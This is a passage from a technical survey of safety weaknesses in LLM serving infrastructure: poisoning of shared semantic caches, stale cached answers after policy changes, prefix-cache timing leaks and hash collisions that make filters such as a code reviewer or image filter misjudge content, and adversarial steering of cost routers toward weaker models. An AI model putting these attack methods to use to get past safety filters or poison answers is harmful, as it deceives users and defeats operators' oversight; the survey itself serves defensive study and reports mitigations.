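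Such overlaps are common. The same researchers replayed three sets of prompts at a threshold of 0.90 and checked whether each hit joined two questions that the benchmark counted as equivalent. The share of hits that did was 15.8% for prompts from LMArena (a site where people compare chatbots), 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks. The benchmark may count fewer questions as equivalent than a typical user would. In a more artificial test with no repeated prompts, *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports that an exact-match cache correctly had no hits, while all of GPTCache's hits were wrong.

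A cache called vCache addresses this by learning its thresholds from feedback and keeping its error rate below a limit that the operator sets. When the limit is strict, the cache can answer few prompts. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache answered under 7% of LMArena prompts from the cache at a limit of 1%, and a newer method answered 8.5–8.8%. The limit covers only disagreement with what the model would have answered. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that the cache repeats the model's own errors.

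### Why similar questions share a key

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in the design. They compare a semantic cache with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short lookup key. Two inputs collide if they have the same key. To make collisions hard to produce on purpose, designers want an avalanche effect, in which a tiny change to the input produces a very different key. A strict version requires that flipping one bit of the input flips each bit of the key with a probability of one half.

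A semantic cache has to match questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. "Can I change my ticket after check-in?" and "I've checked in, can I still change my ticket?" have to lead to the same entry, or the cache saves nothing. But if small changes to a question have small effects on its key, an attacker can search for a different question that matches the same entry.

The paper adds a lower bound on errors. Let h be the probability that a question matches a given entry, and g the probability that the entry's answer would be right for it. Correct hits can make up at most g of all questions, so wrong hits make up at least h − g. Dividing by h gives

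share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h

If an answer suits 1% of questions but the cache gives it to 1.25%, at least a fifth of those hits are wrong. When the share of questions that get the answer (h) is smaller than the share it suits (g), the bound is negative and rules nothing out. The bound therefore proves that a cache that matches too broadly must make mistakes, but not that every useful cache must. It also doesn't model an attacker.

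An embedding reduces a question to a fixed number of values and can lose the one word that changes the answer. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that no comparison of two vectors can recover what the embedding has lost. But the cache also holds the text of the old question and its answer, and a check that uses them does not face this limit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on the two questions' vectors alone, and it caught 61.5% of poisoned entries of a kind absent from its training data. A classifier that used three measurements derived from the text caught 96.7%. The conflict therefore seems unavoidable only for caches that decide by vectors alone.

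Sharing determines who can exploit the conflict. A cache that serves one person can still confuse the two warfarin questions, but a stranger cannot send questions to it directly. A stranger might get text into it another way, for example through a web page that the person's assistant reads, though neither poisoning study tested this. The sharing is also narrower than the term "multi-tenant" suggests. Wu and colleagues note that cloud customers run these caches inside their own applications, so a malicious traveller could affect the airline's other travellers but not another company's users.

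The airline could give each traveller a separate cache, but this would remove most of the savings as well as the risk, because one person rarely asks the same question twice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that separate caches lower the hit rate, but they do not measure by how much. As a compromise, the airline could let every traveller read the shared cache but store only answers that staff have approved. This should stop the attack, which requires that strangers can write to the cache, and keep most of the savings, which probably come from a few common questions.

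### How often poisoning worked

Both teams assumed an attacker with an ordinary user's access, who can send questions and see the replies but cannot edit the cache. The attacker gets the model to give a bad answer to a question that the cache will later match to an innocent one. The service then stores the bad answer automatically.

| System | Attacker's answer returned (Wu and colleagues) | Planted entry retrieved (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) |
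|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 78–94% | 83.1–86.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 76–87% | 78.2–80.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 85–91% | 86.7–88.3% |
| Alibaba Higress | 77–93% | not tested |

The ranges cover three ways of eliciting the bad answer in the NDSS study and two versions of the attack in the ICML study. The two columns measure slightly different things. The ICML paper's main figure, 86%, is the share of innocent questions that retrieved a planted entry from GPTCache. The reply did what the attacker wanted in only 81.1% of cases, because the model sometimes refuses to produce the bad answer in the first place. That test used only 50 innocent questions, whereas Wu and colleagues made 500 attempts per setting, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache.

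The attack could succeed even when a victim's wording differed from the attacker's. Wu and colleagues had a model reword each of 20 target questions in 20 ways, and 95.7% of the rewordings also returned the poisoned answer. The share fell to 70.0% when the attacker knew the embedding model and tuned the planted question to the exact target.

Rate limits offer little protection here. In one version of the ICML attack, the attacker does nearly all the searching offline, on a publicly available embedding model, and sends the service few requests. Keeping the service's embedding model secret helps somewhat. Planted questions matched more than 92% of the time when the attacker used the same model as the service, and 50–87% when the models were different.

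These results come from test systems. Wu and colleagues ran their cloud experiments on their own deployments to avoid harming anyone, and set cache entries to expire after ten seconds on all three clouds. An attacker would have to keep renewing a planted entry, and other traffic on a busy service may push it out before it expires. The researchers argue that occasional hits are enough for advertising or misinformation. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation, while Amazon and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared.

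A false hit can do more damage if the cache stores an agent's actions. In the ICML study, agents chose the correct tool 93.2% of the time in normal use and 8.7% under attack, and the share of correct results fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The figures under attack are presumably the shares still correct, although the paper also defines them as the shares that match the attacker's target, which a successful attack would raise.) In a demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker got the cache to store a reply that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another customer asked about market news, the cache returned that reply, and the agent placed the order from the customer's account.

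A safety filter would probably have allowed the order, because selling shares is not harmful content. The simplest remedy is never to cache an instruction to act on someone's behalf.

### Defences and their cost in hits

*Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) groups existing safeguards into stricter similarity tests, checks of the surrounding context, and checks of the retrieved answer. A stricter similarity test takes the fewest resources. Wu and colleagues' attack kept working as the similarity threshold rose, and its success rate fell sharply only above 0.95. Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the threshold until the cache rejected 5% of valid hits. This blocked 95.5% of ICML-type attacks, but only 37.2% of NDSS-type attacks and 24.0% of a new type that the researchers wrote to read naturally. Raising the threshold also reduces cache hits. In *InstCache* (2024), GPTCache's hit rate on a set of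 chat prompts fell by about a fifth, from 22.00% to 17.68%, when the threshold rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

Screening questions for odd wording is less effective. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so garbled questions score high. But a poisoned question can be fluent, and in the NDSS tests only 22% of the questions a perplexity filter flagged were malicious.

Four other defences go further:

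- Key salting adds a secret phrase to every question before the cache computes its vector, so that an attacker cannot reproduce the vectors exactly.
- The check that Wu and colleagues propose measures how surprising the stored answer is as a reply to the new question. They expect it to struggle with open questions, such as which headset is best, where a planted recommendation sounds natural.
- LaCache, from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and serves the stored one only if it begins in a similar way.
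- The deletion test from Zhang, Yao and colleagues relies on the fact that a poisoned question has two jobs. It has to resemble the victim's question, and it has to contain something extra that produces the bad answer. The test removes parts of the stored question and measures whether the rest moves closer to the new one. Removing part of an honest rewording usually moves it further away. A second check looks at whether the removed words affected the answer, so that a harmless "please answer briefly" does not cause a rejection.

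| Defence | Attacks let through, proposers' tests | Attacks let through, a later paper's tests | Valid hits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key salting | about 62% | 0–63% | not reported at first, 5% later |
| Fit of answer to question | 0–19% | 41–72% | 5% in the later tests |
| LaCache | 0–14% | 0–63% | 7–10 percentage points at first, 5% later |
| Deletion test | 2–18% | none yet | 5–6% |

The defences that did well in their proposers' tests did much worse in the next paper's tests. The check of fit had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 on one set of attacks in its original paper, but it missed about half of the more fluent attacks that Liang and colleagues used. LaCache in turn let through more than 60% of two kinds of attack when Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested it, because a wrong answer can begin much like the right one. Their tests also set a lower limit on how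 many valid hits it could reject. LaCache's own paper reports that stored answers that began correctly and went wrong after the first 20 tokens passed 51% of the time, though such answers were hard to produce and only 17% of attempts succeeded overall. The deletion test is the newest of the four defences, and it may also do worse once others have tried to defeat it.

Defences must also be fast, because a cache exists to save time. Using a language model to judge every hit blocked 70–100% of attacks but took 4.4 seconds per hit. LaCache needs about 69 milliseconds with its optimisations and keeps an estimated 73–97% of the computing savings. The deletion test runs its computation when the cache stores an entry, and adds about 0.1 milliseconds or less per hit.

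The share of hits that the deletion test rejects depends heavily on the traffic. On real prompts, it rejected 30.6% of hits for LMArena, 7.4% for classification and 3.5% for search. Most of the rejected LMArena hits were wrong matches, so rejecting them helped. But about 86% of the search hits were wrong by the benchmark's labels, and the test let nearly all of them through, because it detects planted text rather than mistaken matches in general. It would also miss the warfarin error, since it only trims the beginning and end of a stored question and cannot remove a "not" from the middle.

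### Where the filter sits

An operator can place the safety filter between the cache and the model, so that it checks only questions the cache could not answer. If the cache answers 20% of questions, the filter checks only the other 80%. Every stored answer passed the output filter when the model wrote it, which narrows the gap. But that check was made for an earlier request, and its result may be wrong for the new one.

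The input filter may have blocked the new question, even though the earlier, similar one was acceptable. The two users may also fall under different rules, for example if a publisher runs one cache for both a children's homework helper and a tool for adult novelists. Because the new question never reaches the filter, the filter cannot flag it, and account enforcement has an incomplete record of what the user has asked.

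A filter that checks answers before they are stored runs once per entry, however many people later receive the answer, and keeps recognisably harmful answers out of the cache. A filter that checks after retrieval must run on every hit, but it can judge the new question and the stored answer together under the current rules. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that using a full language model for this second check adds delay and undermines the purpose of the cache. A small classifier adds much less delay.

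If an operator can run only one check, checking after retrieval protects users better than checking before storage. The check before storage is still worth adding because it limits the harm if the later check fails or times out. Neither check replaces the defences against poisoning, since a wrong dose or a planted advertisement can be acceptable under any safety policy.

### An answer that outlives the policy

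At noon on Monday, a parent asks a health assistant how much cough medicine to give a four-year-old. The output filter allows the answer, and the cache stores it for seven days. At noon on Tuesday, the operator decides the assistant should no longer give doses for young children and updates the filter. The cache still returns the stored answer to similar questions until noon the following Monday. If 40 parents a day ask such a question, 240 receive an answer that the new policy forbids.

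Checking the answer before storing it does not help, because it was acceptable on Monday. Checking after retrieval blocks all 240. Without that check, the operator may not notice the problem, because a test that sends the forbidden answer straight to the updated filter will show that the filter works.

A short expiry time limits how long old answers remain in the cache after a policy change. If entries arrive at a steady rate, they have on average half their lifetime left when the policy changes, which is three and a half days here and five seconds under Alibaba's default. The worst case is a cache that has no expiry time and discards the least recently used entry, because each hit renews the entry and a popular answer may stay indefinitely.

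Researchers have measured wrong matches on real prompts and poisoning on test deployments. Stale verdicts and missing flags are inferences from how caches work, and neither poisoning study measured how often they occur. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of stored information. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies AI agents whose memory can still return a policy after someone has revoked it. *Many Steps into One* tested a cache of verified answers that removed entries when it received notice of a change, and it served almost no stale answers. But that cache matched only exact repeats and depended on somebody sending the notice.

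Some checks for outdated facts would not catch an outdated safety verdict. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that looks up current documents before each reuse and tests whether the words of the stored answer appear in them. This could catch an old baggage fee. It would not catch a stored answer that gives the dose of a cough medicine after the operator has decided to stop stating it, because the dose itself has not changed.

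A more direct remedy is to label each entry with the version of the policy that approved it and reuse it only under the same version. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a content-moderation tool that similarly reuses a result only when both the content and the filter's settings are identical. The version has to match exactly, because if the operator only added it to the text of the question, the vector would hardly change and the cache would still reuse an answer approved under an older policy.

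If cache entries carry version labels, every policy change effectively empties the cache. At a hit rate of 20%, the model's load then rises by a quarter until the cache refills, because the model must handle all requests instead of 80% of them. An operator who updates the filter often may prefer to run the stored answers through the new filter instead. A filter that takes 50 milliseconds per answer would check GPTCache's default of 1,000 entries in under a minute.

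## Prefix caches shared between users

A prefix cache stores only a model's computations for the opening of a prompt, so the model still generates every answer anew. Prompts to the same application often begin with the same long instructions, so providers can avoid a lot of repeated computation by sharing the cache between users. However, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening, which is mainly a privacy problem. More rarely, the cache can apply one prompt's computations to a different prompt. If the safety filter is itself a language model, this error can make it misread the text it is supposed to check.

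### What the cache stores

A language model processes text in layers. In most of them, it computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention step then gives token i a weighted average of the values so far,

output_i = Σ w_ij · v_j, summed over all j ≤ i

where the weight w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d) and d is the length of the key vectors. A token therefore draws most on earlier tokens whose keys fit its query. Because the sum stops at i, later text cannot change the result. The keys and values of an opening are the same whatever follows, so a server can compute them once and keep them.

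Cached entries depend on every token before them, so two prompts must match from the first token to share them. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) shows what can happen when they don't match. It cached a passage that followed a person's family name, then reused the cached passage without the name. The model still reproduced the name in 35 of 100 cases, but never did so when the name was absent from the start.

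vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, cuts each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, it identifies each full block by a hash:

hash of block n = H(hash of block n − 1, tokens in block n, extras)

The extras include a hash of any image in the prompt. Since each hash includes the previous one, a match on block 50 implies a match on the 49 blocks before it, unless two different inputs produce the same hash. Suppose an airline's instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each traveller's question comes after them. The second traveller's request can reuse 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens. If the airline put each traveller's name before the instructions, the request could reuse almost nothing.

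The server processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, before it generates the answer token by token. A cache hit shortens prefill, so the first token arrives sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) reports a test on an Nvidia A100 processor in which the first token took 22% as long to arrive for a cached prompt as for an uncached one.

Prefix caching does not bypass ordinary safety filters. The input filter can still read the full prompt, and the output filter checks a new answer. Policy changes also cause fewer problems than in a semantic cache. When the operator edits the instructions, the hashes change for the first edited block and every block after it, so the old entries for those blocks no longer match. A filter that reads the model's activations needs more care because the server does not recompute them for a cached prefix. The filter's results presumably have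 to be stored along with the keys and values.

### An audit of seventeen providers

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether commercial services responded faster to a prompt that another customer had already sent (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, the "victim", sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers also timed entirely new prompts for comparison. They asked for only one token of output, so the response time was the time to the first token.

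They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a one-sided, two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of responses that have arrived by time t. The test uses the largest lead that the suspected hits have at any time:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without caching, both groups come from the same distribution and D should be small. For two samples of 250, the probability of a lead of at least D by chance is roughly exp(−250·D²). Suppose that after 300 milliseconds, 70% of the suspected hits have arrived but only 40% of the misses. Then D is at least 0.3, and the probability is about two in ten billion. Gu and colleagues required a probability below one in a hundred million, and made the threshold stricter when they ran several tests on one service. Each test cost at most $8.44.

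Researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and sharing between customers at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into vectors. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said. The timing test can miss caching. DeepSeek reported cache hits in its responses, but the researchers found no difference in its response times.

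Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper appeared. Sun and Xiao (2026) write in *Isonomy* that providers have since restricted sharing to a single account, so the count of seven describes the market in 2024.

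### From a fast response to someone's prompt

Detecting an average timing difference between cache hits and misses across 500 timings is much easier than telling whether a single timing was a hit or a miss. Sun and Xiao tested how well a classifier could do the latter on an unprotected system. It did best on long shared openings, where it would be right about 59–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

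Cache hits are easier to detect by timing when conditions favor the attacker. GitHub Advisory Database's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, published in May 2025, reports a test with a 70-billion-parameter model on one machine. The test measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cache hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. The AUC was 0.571, close to guessing, when prompts shared one token, and 0.99 when they shared eight. The test used a block size of two tokens. At the default of 16, eight shared tokens would not fill a block and could not produce a hit.

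*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time gap grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster processors and almost disappears under heavy load, when requests spend most of their time in the queue. Gu and colleagues, however, saw no clear effect of model size when they tested a commercial service. A provider may run its larger models on more or faster processors, which could explain the difference.

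To read an unknown prompt, an attacker would have to guess it piece by piece and check each guess. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. One mistake also ruins all later guesses, and even a check that is right 99% of the time would get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's first probe puts the guessed text in the cache and later probes may hit that copy. An earlier laboratory attack did recover prompts, but it needed over 200 measurements per token and had to clear the cache between them.

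The more realistic danger is that an attacker confirms a guess when there are few possibilities, such as which of several patients appears in a clinic's standard form. When Sun and Xiao gave an attacker eight candidate prompts, the attacker picked the right one in 28% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. The attacker used the victim's own account, so separating accounts did not help.

This matters because one account can serve many people, including an application's users, a reseller's customers and anyone with a stolen key. An AI agent may also handle private data and follow instructions hidden in a web page, so an attacker could use it to probe other requests in its account.

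### What a leaked policy is worth

A system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, is a natural target because the same text begins every user's request and may include business secrets or rules about what the assistant must refuse. If the filter is a language model, its own prompt may contain the entire moderation policy.

Someone who knows the policy can avoid attempts that are bound to fail, which raises p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. But the attacker still has to write a request that the filter allows and the model answers. Timing does not reveal the filter's weights or threshold, and many filters are classifiers with no written instructions to leak. Refusals also reveal part of the policy, and some companies publish their system prompts. A filter that works only while its rules are secret is already weak, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers in 1975 not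 to rely on attackers' ignorance of a mechanism.

A leaked prompt is more useful to someone who wants to tamper with the cache, because several such attacks require knowing the exact opening of the victim's prompt.

### Two prompts with the same hash

vLLM finds stored blocks by their hashes. If two different blocks have the same hash, the model may receive the keys and values of the wrong one. It then continues as if it had read text that was not in the prompt.

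In February 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-25183, that let someone deliberately cause hash collisions in the prefix cache. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), vLLM used Python's built-in hash function. Python 3.12 had made the starting value constant, so outsiders could predict the hashes. A person who knew which prompts were in use could then fill the cache with entries made to collide with them. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed this by choosing a new starting value each time the program starts. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists no workaround other than upgrading.

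The advisory estimates that if a cache holds 50,000 messages averaging 300 tokens, an accidental collision will occur about once in a trillion requests. This is easy to check. With 16 tokens per block, the cache holds 937,500 blocks, and each new request adds about 19. If there are 2^64 possible hashes, the chance that a request collides with a stored block is

19 × 937,500 / 2^64 ≈ 1 in a trillion

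Such odds are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate collisions, because an attacker can search for one offline. Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found one in about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores, for roughly $0.05.

The advisory rates the flaw 2.6 out of 10, or low, on the basis that an attack is complex, needs an account and some action by a user, and does limited damage to data integrity. That rating seems fair for a typical chatbot but is probably too low where vLLM runs a safety filter, since an attack there could cause a wrong verdict on harmful content.

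### Attacks on users and attacks on filters

*Cache Me, Catch You* appeared at the same 2026 conference as the semantic-cache study by Wu, Wang and colleagues, but is by a different team. It examined ten frameworks, the programs operators use to run models or build applications on them. Seven have prefix caches. The paper lists five of these as open to prefix collisions (vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and TGI), but not SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. The other three frameworks, LangChain, GPTCache and ModelCache, have semantic caches.

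The researchers sorted six attacks into two groups. "User-oriented fraud" attacks give users false or harmful answers, and "system integrity" attacks disrupt an automated process or get content past a check.

| Group | Attacked component | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-oriented fraud | Shared system prompt | Planted instructions changed later answers | $0.05 |
| User-oriented fraud | Semantic cache | 66% of questions hit a poisoned entry on average, 72% at best | $0.75 |
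| User-oriented fraud | Semantic cache with retrieved documents | Similar success with a fifth as many planted questions | $0.15 |
| System integrity | Code reviewer, through a colliding opening | Missed a malicious package it had previously reported | about $0.05 |
| System integrity | Code reviewer, through one colliding block | Missed a malicious package | about $0.05 |
| System integrity | Image filter | Allowed a forbidden picture it had previously recognised | negligible |

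The three integrity attacks are more relevant to safety filters than the two semantic-cache attacks, which poison stored answers. In each integrity attack, the reviewing model returned a verdict based on the wrong content, so a log would show that everything had been reviewed. The image filter failed because its cache identified pictures by their pixels and ignored their dimensions, so it could treat two pictures that looked different as the same one. GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) rates that flaw 4.2 (medium), and OSV (2025) records a fix in version 0.9.0.

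The researchers demonstrated the four collision attacks on their own machines, with small models, and did not report success rates across many attempts. The tests used vLLM 0.6.4, which predates the fixes. An attacker would usually need to share a cache with the victim, know the opening of the prompt, and plant an entry before ordinary traffic fills the same place. Planting the entry first is hardest for popular prompts, which are almost always in the cache already. Wu, Ying and colleagues note that rate limits would restrict their attacks further.

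The researchers reported the flaws to seven projects, and six confirmed them. vLLM and AIBrix added a random starting value, GPTCache accepted an optional check in which a language model reviews each cache hit, and TensorRT-LLM adopted the improved image handling.

### What protection costs

Of these weaknesses, hash collisions take the least computation to prevent. A secret random starting value adds no noticeable work, and Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then have to spend about $88 million on requests to produce one collision. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 is designed to make collisions infeasible to find, even for someone who knows how it works. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a developer measured 3.64 milliseconds to hash 50,000 tokens with SHA-256, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for the old function.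 SHA-256 has been vLLM's default since version 0.11. Operators can still choose a faster function, but saving about three milliseconds on a 50,000-token prompt hardly seems worth any added risk.

Better hashing does not prevent timing attacks. The simplest remedy for those is a separate cache for each customer. vLLM supports this through a salt, a value that it mixes into the hash of the first block so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. vLLM's documentation says this protects users "without compromising performance", but that is true only if customers had little to share. In tests near full load, Sun and Xiao found that isolating accounts kept 95% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, or 80% where more of the reuse had been between accounts. A provider would need about 5% or 25% more machines, respectively, to make up the difference. Isolation also prevents one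 customer from planting entries for another. An operator still needs strong hashing, because isolation would not have stopped the single-block attack on the code reviewer, where the two colliding blocks were in the same request.

A provider can instead keep the shared cache and delay cache hits so that they look like misses. Users lose the faster responses, but the provider still saves computing time. This is harder when a service runs several copies of a model, because a hit can also affect which copy gets the request and how long it waits there. In Sun and Xiao's tests, hiding most of the timing difference with delays added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request. Their system, Isonomy, estimates how long each request would have taken without the hidden hit and holds the first token until that time has passed. It kept 98% of throughput and added at most a quarter of a second to the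 90th-percentile wait for the first token. Isonomy relies on the assumption that customers cannot detect one another's load through their own response times. The researchers could not detect other customers' load on the Anthropic, OpenAI or Gemini services.

Delaying responses to hide cache hits is useless if the service reveals the hits in some other way. Many providers report the number of cached tokens and charge less for them, and Anthropic leaves them out of its input rate limit. Sun and Xiao therefore count a hidden hit as a miss in usage figures and bills, and say it must also count as a miss in rate limits.

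Selective sharing aims to isolate only the prefixes that need protection. Pennas and colleagues let users share a prefix until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, which allowed up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than isolating every user. *Mirage* (2026) argues that when systems sort prefixes into sensitive and shareable, innocent users whose prefixes are classed as sensitive still lose all the benefit of sharing.

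Within a single account, the operator has to keep users' caches separate. The airline could have its gateway add a different salt for each traveller, but since vLLM mixes the salt into the first block, the server would have to process the 1,000 tokens of instructions again for every new traveller. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ, and estimates from simulations that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. This approach would protect the travellers' details, but an outsider could probably still test guesses about the shared instructions, so the airline should not put anything secret in them.

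## Routers that choose a model by cost

A cost router saves money by sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and the rest to a large one. If the small model refuses harmful requests less often, the router's choice affects whether such a request gets an answer. The router bases that choice on the text of the request, so whoever writes the text can influence it.

Load balancing, failover and expert routing also direct traffic, but they raise different problems from cost routing. The copies of a model behind a load balancer all refuse equally often. Failover sends requests to another model when the first is down. The replacement may be weaker, but a user can't trigger the switch by rewording a request. Expert routing happens inside a single mixture-of-experts model, where some layers contain several sub-networks and a small component picks a few of them for each token. Developers train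 these parts together and can test the model's refusals as a whole, whereas an operator with a cost router has to test every model behind it.

### How a router scores a question

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe the usual design for two models. A small, fast program gives request x a score S(x) for its difficulty and compares it with a threshold τ:

S(x) < τ: use the cheaper model
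S(x) ≥ τ: use the costlier model

The score is often an estimate of how likely the more expensive model is to give the better answer. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) explains how RouteLLM, an open-source family of routers, learns to make this estimate. The routers are trained on 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. One router finds similar past questions and checks which model did better on them. Another, based on matrix factorisation, represents questions and models as vectors and scores how well they match. The other two are BERT, a small language model, and the larger Llama-3 8B, both trained as classifiers.

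The operator sets the threshold using past traffic. Suppose the airline scores 1,000 old questions and picks τ so that 700 fall below it and go to the small model. If the small model costs 1 cent per question and the large one 10 cents, the average cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 cents, which is 63% less than using the large model for every question. This threshold sends about 70% of ordinary questions to the small model, but the share of harmful questions sent there may be much higher or lower.

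Some routers, called cascades, make no prediction. They ask the cheap model first and try a costlier one only if the answer looks poor.

### Difficulty is not danger

A router that measures only difficulty may send many dangerous requests to its weakest model, because harmful tasks, such as writing a phishing email, can be easy.

Let r be the share of harmful requests that go to the weaker model, and let h_weak and h_strong be the shares of harmful requests that each model answers. Every request goes to one model or the other, so

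harmful compliance = r·h_weak + (1 − r)·h_strong

Suppose the weaker model answers 10% of harmful requests, the stronger one answers 1%, and the router sends a share r = 0.7 of harmful requests to the weaker model. The system then answers 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3% of harmful requests. An operator who had tested only the stronger model would expect 1%. If callers can steer the router towards the weaker model, r approaches 1 and the overall rate approaches 10%.

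The formula can also be written as h_strong + r·(h_weak − h_strong), so routing matters only if the models refuse at different rates. The formula applies to routers that pick one model per request. A cascade that treats a refusal as a poor answer and tries the next model gives a harmful request a second chance, so it could do worse than its weakest model. With the same rates and independent refusals, the chance that at least one of two models complies is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%.

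A cheaper model can be safer than a more expensive one, so an operator can't infer refusal rates from price. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ranked twelve open models by usefulness and by security. Foundation-Sec-8B came first in security and ninth in usefulness, while the much larger Qwen3.5-27B came ninth in security and fourth in usefulness. Their security score also covers bias, privacy and ethical judgement, so it is only a rough guide to refusals.

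The formula also counts harmful answers from both models equally, although some can do more damage than others. A capable model's help with a cyberattack may be more useful to an attacker than a small model's. For this reason, some providers deliberately send risky requests to a less capable model, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes.

### Where routers send harmful prompts

Kassem and colleagues (EACL 2026) tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock. They sent each router plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted how many went to the stronger model. The table shows how many did not, which corresponds to r in the formula.

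| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96% |
| BERT | 92% |
| Llama-3 8B classifier | 52% |
| Amazon Bedrock, choosing between Meta models | 30.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock, choosing between Anthropic models | 90% |

The BERT router sent nearly all the simple coding and arithmetic questions to the stronger model, though the weaker one could have answered them just as well. Kassem and colleagues conclude that such routers react more to a question's category than to its difficulty. When they added maths or coding terms to questions on other subjects, an average of 98% went to a different model.

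The harm that results from these shares depends on the models. In one experiment, the matrix-factorisation router chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Mistral complied with every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all the plain ones but complied with 60% when the researchers reworded them persuasively. With r = 0.96, the formula gives a harmful compliance rate of 96% for the plain prompts, compared with zero for GPT-4o alone. The study reports no compliance rates for the Amazon routers. If Anthropic's smaller model refuses as reliably as its larger one, sending it 90% of harmful prompts makes no difference to safety.

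It is unclear why the routers favoured weaker models for these prompts. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weaker model closely resembled training examples, and they suggest that someone may have planted misleading data. A simpler explanation is that voters on Chatbot Arena preferred answers to refusals, which made the more permissive model win. Kassem and colleagues did not test this, and elsewhere they write that similar training examples mostly favoured the stronger model.

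The AdvBench subset is also small, with only 50 prompts, so the BERT router's 92% represents 46 of them. The models are now old, and nobody tried to influence the routers in this test. The results show that r can be high without an attack, but they are a poor estimate of r for any current service.

### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues describe the steering problem as a failure of "control plane integrity". They borrow the term "control plane" from networking for the software that decides which models to use. It has integrity if nobody can subvert its decisions with requests designed to mislead it.

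The definition of control-plane integrity starts from the operator's policy, such as a rule that at most a share ε of requests may go to the expensive model. An attacker violates integrity under this rule by sending requests that push the share above ε. The answers can be normal, because the attacker wants to change which model runs. This differs from a jailbreak, where success depends on the answer.

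An attacker may steer questions to the expensive model to run up the operator's bill, or to use that model at a low price. If an application charges 1 cent per question and the large model costs 4 cents, each question steered to the large model gives the attacker 3 cents' worth of extra service at the operator's expense.

Shafran and colleagues found that adding one short piece of text to almost any question could make a router send it to the stronger, more expensive model. This worked on open-source and commercial routers, including some whose internals they did not know, and it did not make the answers worse. Telling a router in plain words that a question was complex had little effect. Filtering out unnatural text did not solve the problem, because the added text could be made to look ordinary. The researchers suggest watching for users whose questions go to the expensive model unusually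 often.

Later work reached similar results with less information about the router. In *Route to Rome Attack* (ACL 2026), Tang, Yan and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a commercial service that can choose among many models automatically. The attack raised the average share of questions sent to expensive models from 27% to 74% across six sets of questions. On the two sets for which they report prices, the cost per token rose to 2.7 and 2.9 times the original. Learning enough about the router took 120 queries and $0.98, which no ordinary rate limit would prevent. The size of the increase is uncertain because the baseline varied a lot between runs. On school maths problems, the baseline share was 37%, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points.

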